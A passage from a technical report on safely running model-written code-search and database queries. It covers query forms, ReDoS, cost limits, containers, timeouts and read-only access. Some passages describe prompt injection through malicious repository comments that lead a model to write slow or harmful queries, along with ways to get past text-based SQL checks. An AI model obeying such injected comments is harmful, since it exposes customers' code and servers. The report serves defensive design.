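codebadger, the system by Lekssays that audited GGML, takes the same approach with Joern. Its tools have names such as `find_taint_flows`, which traces untrusted data to dangerous operations, and `get_program_slice`, which collects the code that affects one chosen line. The server translates each call into CPGQL. In one test, the agent had six tools of this sort and no way to write its own queries. Its task was to fix a known bug in the XML library libxml2, where a sum of two string lengths could overflow and leave a buffer too small. The agent traced both lengths back to their origins and wrote a correct patch on its first attempt, and the patch closely resembled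 the maintainers' own.

### A menu that includes "unsupported"

The most restrictive design comes from outside code search. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes an assistant used at two gas power plants. When a turbine shuts itself down, engineers must work out which signals could have triggered the shutdown. The control software consists of small blocks connected by signals, so tracing a signal backwards is much like tracing data through a program. At one site, the graph of blocks and signals has about 221,000 nodes.

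The assistant supports eight types of query. Four inspect a single block or signal, and four trace connections. Simple rules recognise common phrases such as "what drives". If no rule applies, a model chooses one of the eight types or marks the request as unsupported. Fixed code then runs a prewritten query for that type.

Without an "unsupported" option, a model has to choose a type and will choose the closest one, so the engineer would get an accurate answer to a different question. The same could easily happen in a code-search service. If a customer asked whether the program stores passwords safely and the form had no suitable type, a model might search for data that flows from a password field to a database. The results would look relevant but would not answer the question.

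Before any query runs, the assistant looks up every name in the graph. If a name is missing, it stops and reports that. If a name is ambiguous, it shows the user the possible matches. Ambiguity is common, and one block name, `RUNG_1`, occurs in more than 150 places in a single unit. This check would be worth copying for code search, because a misspelled method name otherwise produces an empty result, which in a security search looks as if the code has no vulnerabilities.

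Looking up names also makes injection harder, because the mapper accepts only names that exist in the graph. But in code search those names come from the customer's repository, and strangers may have chosen some of them. The mapper still has to escape the names, because a JavaScript method's name can contain quotation marks.

Fu and Gabriel compared this design with an earlier version in which an agent decided for itself which graph operations to call and when to stop. Both versions used the same model, Qwen 3.5 35B, and answered the same 40 questions three times:

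| | Agent | Fixed menu |
|---|---|---|
| Answer score | 85% | 94% |
| Median time | 14.2 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| Tokens per question | 24,000 | 1,200 |

The menu also retrieved the same parts of the graph every time. The agent made from 0 to 31 calls to the graph, so it sometimes answered without looking anything up.

Another model did the scoring. The questions, which Fu and Gabriel generated from templates, were all about the area around one alarm. More importantly, each question belonged to one of the eight supported types. The test therefore shows how well restricting questions to fixed types works when a question fits one of them. How often real questions fit, and how reliably the assistant declines those that don't, remain unknown.

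### Direct, structured and agentic queries compared

*Less Is More* comes closest to a direct comparison for code search. It sets 20 tasks on two Java projects, the utility library Commons Lang and the deliberately insecure web application WebGoat. Models attempted each task in three ways. In the direct approach, the model wrote CPGQL. In the structured approach, it filled in the form. In the agentic approach, it called search tools, one of which ran custom queries, for up to ten steps. Each model had three runs at each task, and a run counted as correct if its results matched those of a handwritten query.

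| Model | Direct | Structured | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43.3% | 58.3% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.0% | 55.0% | excluded |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.7% | 35.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0% | 35.0% | 15.0% |

(The agentic result for Llama 70B is missing because 36 of its 60 runs failed for technical reasons, such as limits on how often the model could be called.)

For Qwen 72B, almost all of the form's benefit came from data-flow tasks, where correct runs rose from 7 to 15 out of 21. The form has labelled fields for the start and end of a flow, so the model no longer has to get the direction of `reachableBy` right. The form made no difference on tasks that combined data flow with other conditions.

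Direct queries nearly always ran. Qwen 72B's ran without error 98.3% of the time, but well under half of them returned the right results, so a service that treated running without error as a sign of success would usually be wrong.

The form helped the two small models mostly by changing how they failed. Many of the forms they wrote were invalid and never reached the mapper, but the models returned wrong results less often. When Qwen 7B wrote CPGQL directly, 68% of its runs ended in a wrong result. With the form, 30% did, and another 35% ended in a refusal. For Llama 8B, wrong results fell from 70% to 18%. In a security service, a refusal is much better than a wrong answer because the customer at least knows that something failed.

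*Less Is More* suggests preventing invalid forms with guided decoding, in which the software that runs the model blocks any token that would break the schema. That would remove the refusals, but some of them would probably become valid forms with the wrong contents.

The agentic approach did worst, and with Qwen 72B it used about eight times as many tokens as the structured one. Formatting may explain part of the gap, since the agent had to write out its results as text. When the scoring accepted partial matches, the score for Qwen 72B's agent rose from 25% to 35%, still below the direct approach. Qwen 72B solved 13 of the 20 tasks at least once with the form, while its agent solved six of those 13 and none of the seven that the form missed.

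NEO's agent also calls search tools and does well with them, but in an audit each search depends on what earlier searches found, so nobody can write the whole sequence in advance. Every task in *Less Is More* has a single query as its answer, so an agent that plans several steps has more chances to go wrong and little to gain. A form would be the better choice for the customer's question about process launches, but it would not be enough for "find the security problems in this repository".

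All four models in the comparison came out in 2024. Newer models write better CPGQL and manage longer sequences of tool calls, so the gaps may be smaller today. But the fixed menu still won by nine points in Fu and Gabriel's test, which used a model from 2026. The safety argument for a form doesn't depend on these figures, because a model that writes flawless CPGQL can still follow instructions in a malicious comment, and the malicious query it writes would presumably work.

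### What a restricted form gives up

A form can express only the kinds of questions its engineers expected. The mapper in *Less Is More* covers all 20 tasks because the same person wrote both the mapper and the tasks. A company's customers would ask questions the engineers did not expect, and each new kind of question would need a new query type, template and tests.

codebadger shows how soon an agent wants more than the fixed tools. In the GGML audit, the agent used the raw-query tool to find over 100 calls to `snprintf`, a C function for writing formatted text, as well as the allocations mentioned earlier. In an audit of the image library libtiff, where the agent discovered a way for a crafted image to make the program read past the end of a buffer, it used a raw query to confirm that nothing checked the relevant offset first. Lekssays notes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 still sometimes got these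 raw queries wrong.

Some evidence suggests that restricting a query's form makes it miss vulnerabilities. IRIS, an earlier system, lets a model choose only the sources and sinks, and puts them into CodeQL queries that experts wrote. Li and colleagues tested it on 132 known vulnerabilities in Java programs, and it found 68. When they kept IRIS's sources and sinks but used queries that MoCQ had written, the total rose to 82, and false alarms rose from 324 to 383. Some teams would gladly accept the 59 extra false alarms to find 14 more vulnerabilities.

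A service can offer both a form and a raw-query tool, but then its safety depends on the raw-query tool, because an attacker who can influence the model will have it use whichever route has the weaker checks. Raw queries should therefore go through the allowlist and run in an isolated process, even if the model rarely sends one. codebadger runs its sessions in containers, which helps. The engineers should also log raw queries and add any that customers repeatedly need to the form.

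### CodeQL's binding rule

QL has a shape check built into the language. The result of a query has to be finite, so CodeQL's compiler requires every variable to be bound, which means that at least one part of the query must restrict the variable to a finite set of values. The compiler rejects this query, because there are infinitely many integers:

`from int i select i`

The error message is `'i' is not bound to a value`. If the query includes `where i in [0 .. 9]`, as in an example from CodeQL's documentation, the compiler accepts it and the engine returns ten numbers. The rule also applies to predicates, the named conditions that programmers combine into longer queries. The compiler reports an error whenever it can prove that a predicate leaves a variable unrestricted.

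Most searches of code satisfy the rule without trying. In `from MethodCall c`, the variable can only be one of the calls in the database, and there are finitely many of those. A model is more likely to break the rule with text:

`from string s where s.matches("%exec%") select s`

This query describes every possible string that contains "exec", whether or not it occurs in the program. There are infinitely many such strings, so the condition doesn't bind `s`. The query was probably meant to find the strings that appear in the code, and the model can get those by starting from `StringLiteral`, the type that represents them.

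The compiler checks the form of a condition without working out which values satisfy it. Only one integer is greater than 3 and less than 5, but comparisons of that kind never bind a variable, so the compiler rejects a query that relies on them to bind one. The condition `x = 1 or y = 1` binds neither variable, because each half leaves the other variable free. False rejections are easy to fix, since the error message identifies the variable at fault. The rule that causes them needs no list of forbidden words, and renaming something in a query doesn't get around it.

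The rule guarantees that a result is finite, which is a long way from small. This query passes:

`from MethodCall a, MethodCall b select a, b`

The query would return every pair of calls in the program, which is about 39 billion pairs for a program with as many calls as GGML.

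## Limiting the size of a query and predicting its cost

How long a query runs depends mostly on how much work the engine has to do, which the query's length predicts poorly. The query for every pair of calls, for example, is only 43 characters long, far below the company's limit of 2,000. A size limit is still worth having, because some failures are caused by the size of the query itself.

### What a service can limit in advance

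A service can count several things in a query before running it:

| Limit on | What it protects | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | the parser and every check after it | a short query that runs for hours |
| Nesting depth | parsers that can run out of memory on deep brackets | slow queries with little nesting |
| Alternatives in a pattern | the memory that holds the compiled pattern | slow loops |
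| Repetition counts | the same memory, and matching time | `*` and `+`, which have no count |
| Clauses and variables | the engine, from huge numbers of combinations | two variables over a large program |
| Traversal depth | the engine, from huge numbers of paths | a single step from a very large starting set |
| Queries per batch | other customers' share of the server | one slow query |

The character limit also caps some of the others. For example, a query of 2,000 characters can't nest brackets more than 1,000 deep. That is still too deep for many parsers, which call themselves once per level and crash when they run out of stack, the memory set aside for such calls. The service can protect the parser by roughly counting the open brackets in the raw text before parsing it. The customer's query about process launches has only two levels, so a limit of 20 would rarely block a legitimate query.

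Traversal depth is the number of steps a graph query may take from its starting point. If every method calls ten others, a method starts 1,000 chains of three calls and a million chains of six. A search that marks the methods it has visited never visits more methods than the program contains, but a search that lists the chains has to produce every chain. codebadger's tool for building call graphs therefore takes a maximum depth, as Lekssays describes. With a limit of six, however, the search misses a dangerous chain of seven calls, and the customer sees an empty result.

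The batch limit is for models that send many queries at once. If a model sends 200 queries that take 29 seconds each, every query is within the company's 30-second limit, but together they occupy the engine for more than an hour and a half.

### How a short regular expression can run for hours

Many programming languages match regular expressions by backtracking. The matcher tries one way of fitting the pattern to the text, and if that fails, it returns to its most recent choice and tries another. This is usually fast, but it becomes very slow when part of a pattern can fit the same stretch of text in many ways and none of them leads to a full match.

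Bhuiyan, Çakar and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a review of research on this problem, use the pattern `(aa*)*` as an example. The inner part, `aa*`, matches a run of one or more `a`s, and the outer star allows any number of runs. Suppose the pattern has to match the whole of `aaab`. The `b` makes this impossible, but a backtracking matcher still works through the possibilities:

1. It takes all three `a`s as one run, reaches the `b` and fails.
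2. It takes a run of two and a run of one, and fails at the `b`.
3. It takes a run of one and a run of two, and fails at the `b`.
4. It takes three runs of one, and fails at the `b`.

The matcher can either continue the run or start a new one between any two neighbouring `a`s, so each extra `a` doubles the number of ways to divide them into runs. Three `a`s can be divided in four ways, and 30 in more than 500 million. If the text were just `aaa`, the first attempt would succeed, so a programmer who tests only matching text won't notice the problem.

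Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) timed this kind of failure while studying the security of websites that language models had written. One of them, a matchmaking site by Grok, turned whatever visitors typed into its search box into a regular expression. In a separate test in JavaScript, Kordonsky and colleagues ran a slow pattern on strings of `a`s that ended in an exclamation mark:

| Input length | Time |
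|---|---|
| 10 characters | 0.07 ms |
| 15 characters | 0.24 ms |
| 20 characters | 6.54 ms |
| 25 characters | 208.26 ms |
| 30 characters | 6,655 ms |

From 20 characters onwards, every five extra characters multiply the time by about 32, so the time doubles with each character. At that rate, 40 characters would take about 1.9 hours and 50 would take 81 days.

A model could easily write such a pattern by accident. To find Java methods, it might propose `(\w+\s*)+\(`, which matches one or more words followed by an opening bracket. The pattern has 11 characters and looks reasonable. But the space after each word is optional, so the matcher can split one long word into pieces, as it did with the run of `a`s. If the 38-character constant `REQUEST_PARAMETER_MAXIMUM_LENGTH_BYTES` appears in the code with no bracket after it, a simple backtracking matcher has more than 100 billion ways to split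 it. Requiring a space between words, as in `(\w+\s+)*\w+\s*\(`, removes the exponential growth.

Slow regular expressions caused outages at Stack Overflow in 2016 and Cloudflare in 2019, though Bhuiyan and colleagues note that neither involved an attacker. Deliberately causing such a slowdown is called a regular expression denial of service (ReDoS) attack. It requires a backtracking engine, a slow pattern and text that the attacker controls. On an ordinary website, a developer has written the pattern and the attacker supplies only the text. In code search, an attacker could supply both by adding the text to the repository, along with a comment that gets the model to propose the slow pattern.

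Less extreme slowdowns also matter more in code search than on websites. Two loops side by side, as in `a*a*`, make the work grow as a power of the text's length instead of exponentially. *PUFFERDOS* (2026), which describes a generator of slow inputs, explains that a matcher may have to try every way of dividing *n* characters among *k* neighbouring loops, which takes on the order of *n*<sup>*k*−1</sup> steps. A search that can begin anywhere in a line takes even more steps, because the matcher repeats the attempt from each starting position.

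Bhuiyan and colleagues criticise research that needs inputs of 100,000 characters or more to produce a noticeable delay, since common web servers limit request headers to about 8,000. But source files have no such limit, and build tools often put a whole JavaScript program on one line, which can easily exceed 100,000 characters.

### Matching without backtracking

The most thorough remedy is a different kind of matcher, based on an algorithm Ken Thompson published in 1968. It treats a pattern as an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them as each character arrives, and keeps a list of all the states it could be in. After three `a`s, it could have reached the same state of `(aa*)*` by several routes, but the list contains that state only once. The matcher therefore makes at most one pass over the automaton for each character, and the total time grows in proportion to the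 length of the text.

RE2, a library that Google has used since 2006, works this way. Google designed it to run patterns from untrusted users safely, according to Google's *RE2, a regular expression library*. It therefore suits a service that runs model-written patterns. RE2 also avoids recursion, so deep nesting can't exhaust its stack.

In exchange, RE2 doesn't support two features that are useful for searching code. A backreference matches text that the pattern captured earlier, so `(\w+) = \1;` finds lines that assign a variable to itself. Look-around checks the surrounding text without including it in the match, so `exec(?!ute)` finds `exec` but skips `execute`. The syntax pattern `$X = $X` can find the self-assignments instead, and RE2 can find `exec` as a whole word with `\bexec\b`. More complicated uses may need a second search to filter the results of the first.

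Backreferences can make a regular expression slow to match even without nested loops. *Regular Expression Denial of Service Induced by Backreferences* (2026) describes an exploit against rules from Snort, a program that looks for attacks in network traffic. An input of about 3,000 characters slowed Snort by 0.7 to 1.2 seconds. One attempt at a match took time proportional to the square of the input's length, and repeating the attempt from different positions made the total time proportional to the cube of the length.

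The risk depends on the programming language. Bhuiyan and colleagues rate the standard regex engines of Rust and Go as safe and find no defences in Python's. JavaScript, Java, Ruby, C#, PHP and Perl have partial defences. Node.js, the usual way to run JavaScript on a server, has had a non-backtracking engine since about 2020, but it is off by default. That may be why the JavaScript timings in 2026 were still so bad.

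Bhuiyan and colleagues also tested the newer engines on 1,000 patterns that an earlier tool had predicted to be slow. With the optional defences switched on, exponential slowdowns disappeared in JavaScript and C#, but some remained in Java and Ruby.

The Java result matters for Joern, which runs on Java and treats the argument of `name` as a regular expression. If the company moves only its text search to RE2, a model can still send a slow pattern inside a CPGQL string. An attacker could add a 40-character method name to the repository for that pattern to match.

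One way to avoid this is to take regular expressions out of the Joern query. The service can fetch the program's method names from Joern once and match the model's pattern against them with RE2J, a version of RE2 for Java. It can then pass the matching names to Joern's literal step, `nameExact`. The list of names is short even for GGML, which has only 8,667 methods.

### Short patterns that expand

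RE2's guarantee concerns the length of the text, but the pattern can also make matching slow, especially if it specifies an exact number of repetitions. The expression `a{1000}` matches 1,000 `a`s, and RE2's automaton needs a separate state for each of them. Nested counts multiply, so the 17 characters of `((a{10}){10}){10}` also stand for 1,000 `a`s. Adding another pair of brackets and another `{10}` would take six more characters and raise the number of `a`s to 10,000.

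A guard should therefore limit both the length of a pattern's text and the size of the compiled pattern. RE2 limits repetition counts to 1,000, according to its syntax reference. It also has a configurable memory budget and reports an error when it runs out. By default, the tables it builds while matching can use up to 8 MiB, according to *re::engine::RE2*, the documentation for a Perl module that uses the library.

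Long patterns can run quickly. The same documentation describes a test pattern that lists every three-letter combination from `aaa` to `zzz`, which comes to 17,576 alternatives and about 70,000 characters, including separators. RE2 matched a string against it about 555,000 times a second. The company's 2,000-character limit would block that pattern but allow the 11-character one that can run for hours.

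Some patterns that fit within RE2's limits are still slow. Turoňová, Holík and colleagues (2022), in *Counting in Regexes Considered Harmful*, studied this weakness using patterns such as this one from Snort:

`%[^\x0d\x0a]{1000}`

The pattern matches a percent sign followed by 1,000 characters, none of which is a line break. When the text contains many percent signs, each one in the last 1,000 characters might be the start of a match, and the matcher has to track them all. RE2 normally saves time by caching the combinations of states it has already seen. This pattern has more than 2<sup>1000</sup> possible combinations, so some texts can keep producing new ones, each with up to 1,000 states to update. The running time is still proportional to the length of the text, but each character takes much longer to process.

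Turoňová and colleagues built a generator for texts that slow down regular-expression matching and tested it on 8,099 real patterns whose repetition limits added up to more than 20. On random texts of about 50 MB, RE2 took an average of 0.14 seconds, and only 10 patterns took more than 10 seconds. On generated texts of the same size, 1,116 patterns took more than 10 seconds and 110 took more than 100 seconds. Ordinary source code is therefore unlikely to cause such slowdowns, but an attacker could cause them by adding a specially made file to a repository.

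Patterns with small counts or none were much safer. Turoňová and colleagues filtered 435,166 of these by starting to build the full automaton for each and stopping if it reached 1,000 states. Only 518 did, and the generator found texts that slowed RE2 beyond 10 seconds for about six of them. The filter would have let through as safe 24 patterns that the generator had slowed in other engines, but none that it had slowed in RE2. Before running a model's pattern, a service could use the same test to predict whether it might be slow.

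An even simpler rule would be to refuse any pattern whose repetition limits add up to more than 20. In the data Turoňová and colleagues collected, this rule would have refused fewer than 2% of the patterns their tool supported. Patterns for code search may differ, but few searches need a repetition limit as high as 1,000.

A better matcher could make the rule unnecessary. *Regex Matching with Counting-Set Automata* (Turoňová, Holík and colleagues, 2020) describes a prototype that can handle large repetition counts because it keeps sets of counter values instead of making a separate state for every repetition.

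### Tools that detect slow patterns

If a service has to use a backtracking engine, it can first run a detector on each pattern. Some detectors analyse the pattern, for example by looking for one loop inside another. Others generate texts and measure how much work the matcher does on them. Hybrid tools analyse the pattern for possible problems and then test whether those problems occur.

Mahassadi, Khoury and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of ReDoS Vulnerabilities and ReDoS Detection Tools*, compared five detectors. Their largest dataset was 2,853 patterns from RegexLib, a public collection that programmers copy from. They also took 323 patterns from programs with known ReDoS vulnerabilities and 330 from the repaired versions. The results for RegexLib varied enormously:

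| Detector | Method | Patterns flagged in RegexLib |
|---|---|---|
| Saferegex | analysis | 608 (21.3%) |
| RAT | analysis | 74 (2.6%) |
| Rescue | generated texts | 211 (7.4%), plus 680 timeouts |
| ReDoSHunter | hybrid | at most 517 (18.1%) |
| Revealer | hybrid | 198 (6.9%) |

(The figure for ReDoSHunter adds up five kinds of slow pattern, and one regular expression may count under several.)

Across all three datasets, the five detectors flagged 1,411 patterns between them. Of these, 1,051 (74%) were flagged by only one detector, and just five were flagged by all five.

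The disagreement alone doesn't show which detector is right, and Mahassadi and colleagues suspect that many of Saferegex's warnings are false. But some of the tools also missed patterns behind published vulnerabilities. RAT and Saferegex both missed a pattern in which an optional group contained two adjacent loops that accept many of the same characters. RAT and Revealer missed another pattern, which contained a backreference.

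A service that refuses every pattern flagged by any of the five detectors would refuse about 40% of the patterns in this test, while one that refuses only patterns flagged by all five would refuse almost none. Mahassadi and colleagues propose a compromise that requires certain pairs of tools to agree, which marks 440 of the RegexLib patterns, or 15%, as vulnerable. They derived this rule by inspecting samples of the same data, so it needs to be tested on new patterns before anyone relies on it.

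Detectors also take time. Bhuiyan and colleagues cite a comparison in which Rescue was 2,055 times slower than a tool that only analysed the pattern. For a single search, running the pattern with a time limit could take less time than checking whether it is safe.

The same disagreement makes it hard to say how often models write slow patterns. In *WildCode Revisited*, Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025) extracted 1,203 regular expressions from code that ChatGPT wrote for real users in 2023 and 2024. Using four of the same detectors, they judged 354 (29.4%) vulnerable. They think this is probably an overcount, partly because a slow pattern is harmless if it runs in a safe engine or is never given hostile text.

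The individual detectors give a much wider range. Saferegex flagged 568 of the patterns, or 47%, and Revealer flagged 16, or 1.3%. Revealer predicted exponential growth in only two. The conversations involved GPT-3.5 and early versions of GPT-4, so the rate for current models could be quite different. None of ChatGPT's replies warned that a pattern might be slow, whether ChatGPT or the user had written it. A service should not rely on the model to identify its own slow patterns.

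### Pairing every call with every other

A query can also be slow because it produces too many combinations, and changing the matcher doesn't fix that. In `from MethodCall a, MethodCall b select a, b`, each variable can be any of the 198,006 calls in a program the size of GGML, which gives 39 billion pairs, or 19.6 billion if each pair is counted once and calls paired with themselves are left out. An engine that handled a million pairs a second would need nearly 11 hours to go through all 39 billion. Storing each pair as two eight-byte numbers would take about 627 GB. A third variable would raise the number of combinations to almost eight quadrillion.

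A model could have a good reason to pair calls, as Joern's query for race conditions does with file operations. The amount of computation depends on how much the query narrows the calls before pairing them. Pairing only the 300 or so potentially dangerous operations from the GGML audit would give about 90,000 combinations.

An extra condition can also make a query much cheaper. This one asks only for pairs of calls in the same method:

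`from MethodCall a, MethodCall b where a.getEnclosingCallable() = b.getEnclosingCallable() select a, b`

GGML averages about 23 calls per method. If every method had that many, the query would produce about 4.5 million pairs, a large but manageable number. The new query is more than twice as long as the old one and returns less than a thousandth as many results. A strict limit on length or clauses might therefore lead a model to delete the condition that makes its query manageable. The service should limit the number of variables more strictly than the number of conditions.

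A guard can roughly predict how much work a query like this will take. It finds the variables in the syntax tree, looks up how many values each can have, and multiplies those numbers unless an equality links the variables. The counts are easy to get because codebadger already has a tool that returns the number of methods and calls. If the product exceeds, say, 100 million, the service can refuse the query before the engine starts.

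The guard has to check what each condition does. The condition `a != b` mentions both variables but removes only 198,006 of the 39 billion pairs. Even an equality condition may leave too many pairs. If 50,000 calls in a program go to the same logging method, a query for pairs of calls to the same method returns at least 2.5 billion results. The guard could not detect this from the average number of calls per method. It could also miss a pairing inside a library predicate unless it examines the predicate too.

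The same query text would produce only 10,000 pairs for a program with 100 calls. Limiting the number of variables restricts how steeply the cost can rise with program size, but predicting the cost requires the program's actual counts.

Limiting the size of a regular expression can bound its running time if the engine is RE2, because the number of steps is at most roughly the number of states multiplied by the length of the text. GGML's source has about 10 million characters, assuming 40 per line, so a pattern with 1,000 states needs at most about 10 billion steps and one with 20 states needs at most about 200 million. The service can use this calculation to choose its limit on compiled size. In a backtracking engine, a pattern of only 11 characters can take hours, so the service has to rely on a time limit instead.

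## Running a model's query under the same limits as a person's

The company would need a time limit even without a model, because its analysts write CPGQL by hand and can just as easily ask for every pair of calls in a program. The simplest arrangement is to run everyone's queries the same way. Once a model's query has passed the guards, the service runs it with the same function, permissions, timeout and memory limit as an analyst's query, and records it in the same log.

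A model's query must never run under looser limits than one a person typed, but it can go through extra checks first, such as the allowlist.

codebadger has roughly this design. Lekssays (2025), in *joern-mcp*, documents it under its earlier name. The sample code for adding a new search tool hands its query to a shared query executor, so a developer who adds a tool doesn't have to write another timeout, or remember to.

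### Why one path is safer than two

If people's queries and models' queries run through separate paths, the engineers have two timeouts to set and two permission checks to maintain. Sooner or later somebody fixes a fault in one path and forgets the other, and an attacker needs only the weaker one. Nobody may notice the fault because ordinary users never run into it, as with a gap in a denylist. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) make this point in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* and recommend keeping the protective code small enough for people to inspect line by line.

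Two more of their design principles apply directly. Complete mediation means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". At the company, every query must pass the check on whose code it may read, whether it came from an analyst, a model or a nightly job. Least privilege means giving every program and user only the permissions the job requires. A model that searches one customer's repository needs to read that repository's graph and very little else. Levchenko (2017) was still teaching both principles from the original page in *CSE 127*, a computer security course.

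Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because permissions can change. codebadger saves each graph because building one takes 2 to 10 minutes, while a session that reuses one starts in 10 to 30 seconds. According to the 2025 documentation, it looks up a saved graph by the source path, the language and any exclusion patterns, but not by the user. A hosted service would have to check permission again before reusing a graph, or a customer who had lost access to a private repository might still be able to search it.

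A single path also makes results comparable. Suppose a customer disputes a finding and an analyst reruns the model's query. If the model's run was limited to 10 seconds and the analyst's to 60, the analyst may get twelve results where the model got an error, and the reason may take some work to find. When both runs use the same limits and the same graph, a difference is much more likely to mean that something is wrong.

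The log should record who asked, whether a person or a model wrote the query, the exact text that ran, how long it took and how it ended. *From Questions to Queries to Insights* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a trace of this kind. Local models write SQL, the standard database query language, to answer questions about 4.4 million road crashes in Wisconsin. The trace includes each component's output and separate timings for the model, the database connection and the query, so an engineer can tell a slow model from a slow query.

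### Files, networks and containers

Joern's server has no sandbox, so the operating system has to restrict what a CPGQL query can do. This is normal for a general-purpose language. Apache Groovy, another language that runs on Java, has a *threat model* that treats access to files, networks and processes as "the product, not a vulnerability", and places the trust boundary at the scripts an application chooses to run.

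The first restriction is on files. The service can mount the customer's repository and the saved graph as read-only, so the operating system blocks any changes to them. Because Joern may need space for temporary files, the service can add an empty directory and delete it afterwards. The query `cpg.method.name #> outFile` could then write to the temporary directory but not overwrite the customer's source.

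The second limit is on network access. A query that reads a customer's code can do much less harm if it has no way to send the code anywhere. Luo and colleagues describe how Sieve, the log-search system, runs its scripts in a subprocess with no network access. A service built on Joern may need the network to download a repository from GitHub, so it should download the code in one container and run the queries in another without network access. Private repositories also need an access token, which Git can store in the repository's configuration file. A query that reads files could find the token there, so the engineers should remove it before the first query runs.

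A container gives a group of processes their own view of the files and network, and it can limit their memory and processor time. It shares the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel could let a process escape the container. In the 2025 documentation, codebadger gives each session its own Docker container. In a later README in Lekssays's *codebadger*, users start a Joern server in Docker before they start the tool server. The newer README reproduced in Claude Code Plugin Marketplace's *Codebadger* describes a separate pool of workers for each graph, and a choice between "shared" and "pool" deployments. This choice matters for a company with many customers, because if two customers' graphs sit in one process, a query that gets past the guards might reach both.

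The container also has to be hard to reach from outside. By default, codebadger's tool server accepts connections on every network interface of its machine. Glama's registry listing, *CodeBadger*, gives nine settings for the server, none of which is a password. If the company puts its guards in a separate program in front of codebadger and leaves the port open, anyone on the network can send a query straight to Joern and skip them all, which violates complete mediation.

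### Why the database should enforce read-only access

Two systems outside code search prevent writes in different ways. Ijaz (2026), in *SQL Query Engine*, describes a service in which a model writes queries for the PostgreSQL database. As soon as the service connects, it puts the connection into read-only mode. The model can still write `DELETE FROM orders`, but PostgreSQL won't run it.

The crash-data workflow inspects the query's text instead. Its validator accepts only a single statement that begins with `SELECT` or `WITH`, and it rejects prohibited write operations. It also checks that the columns exist and that the query is valid SQL for an Oracle database. The component that runs the query repeats the read-only check immediately before it opens the data. This helps if another part of the program changes the query after validation or sends one that skipped the validator. But both checks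 apply the same test to the same text, so a query that wrongly passes the first will also pass the second.

One way to fool a text check is to call a function. Imagine a PostgreSQL database in which somebody has defined a function that clears out old orders:

`SELECT purge_old_orders()`

The statement begins with `SELECT` and contains no forbidden word. The `DELETE` is in the definition of the function it calls, which the validator doesn't check. In read-only mode, PostgreSQL starts the function but blocks the `DELETE`. A validator has to predict from the text what a query will do, whereas PostgreSQL checks each operation when it happens, however the query reached it. PostgreSQL also uses the same parser to check the query and to run it, so the check can't interpret the text differently.

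According to PostgreSQL's manual, read-only mode forbids commands such as `INSERT`, `UPDATE`, `DELETE`, `DROP` and `COPY FROM`, but doesn't prevent all writes to disk. It doesn't forbid `COPY TO`, which an account with full administrative rights can use to write a file on the server or even start a program there.

A session can also turn off its own read-only mode. According to PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION* page, a transaction can override the session's default. If a service lets a model send several statements at once, the first could end the read-only transaction and the second could delete a table. Zhu and colleagues' rule of one statement per query prevents this, so checking the text still helps.

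An account without write permission is a stronger safeguard than either method, because nothing the model sends can give the account new permissions. Neo4j, the graph database company, recommends using such an account as the foundation for its own server for model-written queries. The server also has a read-only setting that removes the tool for writing. Removing that tool is weaker on its own, because it works only if the remaining tool never passes on a query that writes.

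Joern has no equivalent of such an account because the query and the graph share a process, with no separate database to block an operation. The read-only mount and the container have to enforce the limits instead.

### Stopping a query that runs too long

The company's limits of 30 seconds and 150 results are also codebadger's defaults for a raw query. In the 2025 documentation, however, both are parameters of the tool, so a model can ask for an hour by adding `"timeout": 3600`. The server has a separate timeout setting, which is 300 seconds in that documentation's sample configuration and 30 seconds in the later README. When a query times out, Lekssays suggests raising both timeouts. This is sensible for a researcher with a laptop, but a hosted service should let the model ask only for less than 30 seconds, never for more. codebadger already has a ceiling like this for call graphs, where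 a caller can choose a depth of up to 15.

Some legitimate complex queries will probably run slightly over the 30-second limit. Lekssays gives typical times of 5 to 30 seconds for complex queries and half a second to 2 seconds for simple ones. The crash-data workflow has the same limit, but its median query took only 4.1 to 4.8 seconds with models that reliably wrote executable SQL.

| System | Time limit | Result limit | Protection against writes |
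|---|---|---|---|
| codebadger (raw queries) | 30 seconds | 150 results | Docker container |
| SQL Query Engine | none | 50 rows | read-only connection |
| Crash-data workflow | 30 seconds | 5,000 rows | text check, done twice |
| Neo4j's server | 30 seconds | adjustable number of tokens | read-only account, no write tool |

Ijaz limits the number of attempts at a question and acknowledges that a timeout would be a useful addition.

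A timeout does little to protect the server if it only stops the client from waiting. A forum discussion, *how to set query timeout in relation to statement timeout*, describes this problem in a common JavaScript library for PostgreSQL. When the library's own timeout expires, it stops waiting for an answer, but the database may continue to work on the query. In that case, the user sees an error while the server is still busy, and if the model tries again, a second copy of the query runs alongside the first.

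PostgreSQL can stop the work itself with the `statement_timeout` setting. According to the settings reference postgresqlco.nf, it is off by default and any user can change it. It applies to each statement separately, so ten statements of 29 seconds can run for almost five minutes under a 30-second limit. Bytebase's *Postgres Timeout Explained* describes `transaction_timeout`, added in version 17, which limits the whole transaction. A model that can send several statements can switch these limits off in the first one, which is another reason to allow only one.

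Stopping a Joern query is harder because Java has no safe way to force a running thread to stop. A program can only request a stop, and a thread in a long loop may never check for the request. The dependable method is to kill the whole process or container. This adds little delay, since Lekssays reports that loading a graph for a session's first query takes 3 to 5 seconds. The engineers should test this method with an endless query, `while (true) {}`, and check that the processor goes idle after the 30-second limit.

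Memory needs a limit of its own, since a query can exhaust it well before the time runs out. People had this problem long before models did. Joern's *Performance Tuning* page, from an early version of the tool, warns that this short query could use up all of the server's memory:

`getAllStatements().astNodes().id`

That version kept in memory every node and edge a query touched until it returned the results, so a limit on results would not have helped.

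codebadger now gives Joern a heap of at most 4 GB. (The heap is the memory in which a Java program keeps its data.) Lekssays estimates that a medium-sized project's graph takes up 2 to 5 GB, so the limit may be tight before any query has run. The container should have a somewhat higher limit, because Java also uses memory outside the heap. A query that hits either limit can bring down the whole process, along with any other customer's query that happens to be running in it.

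### When people already have too much access

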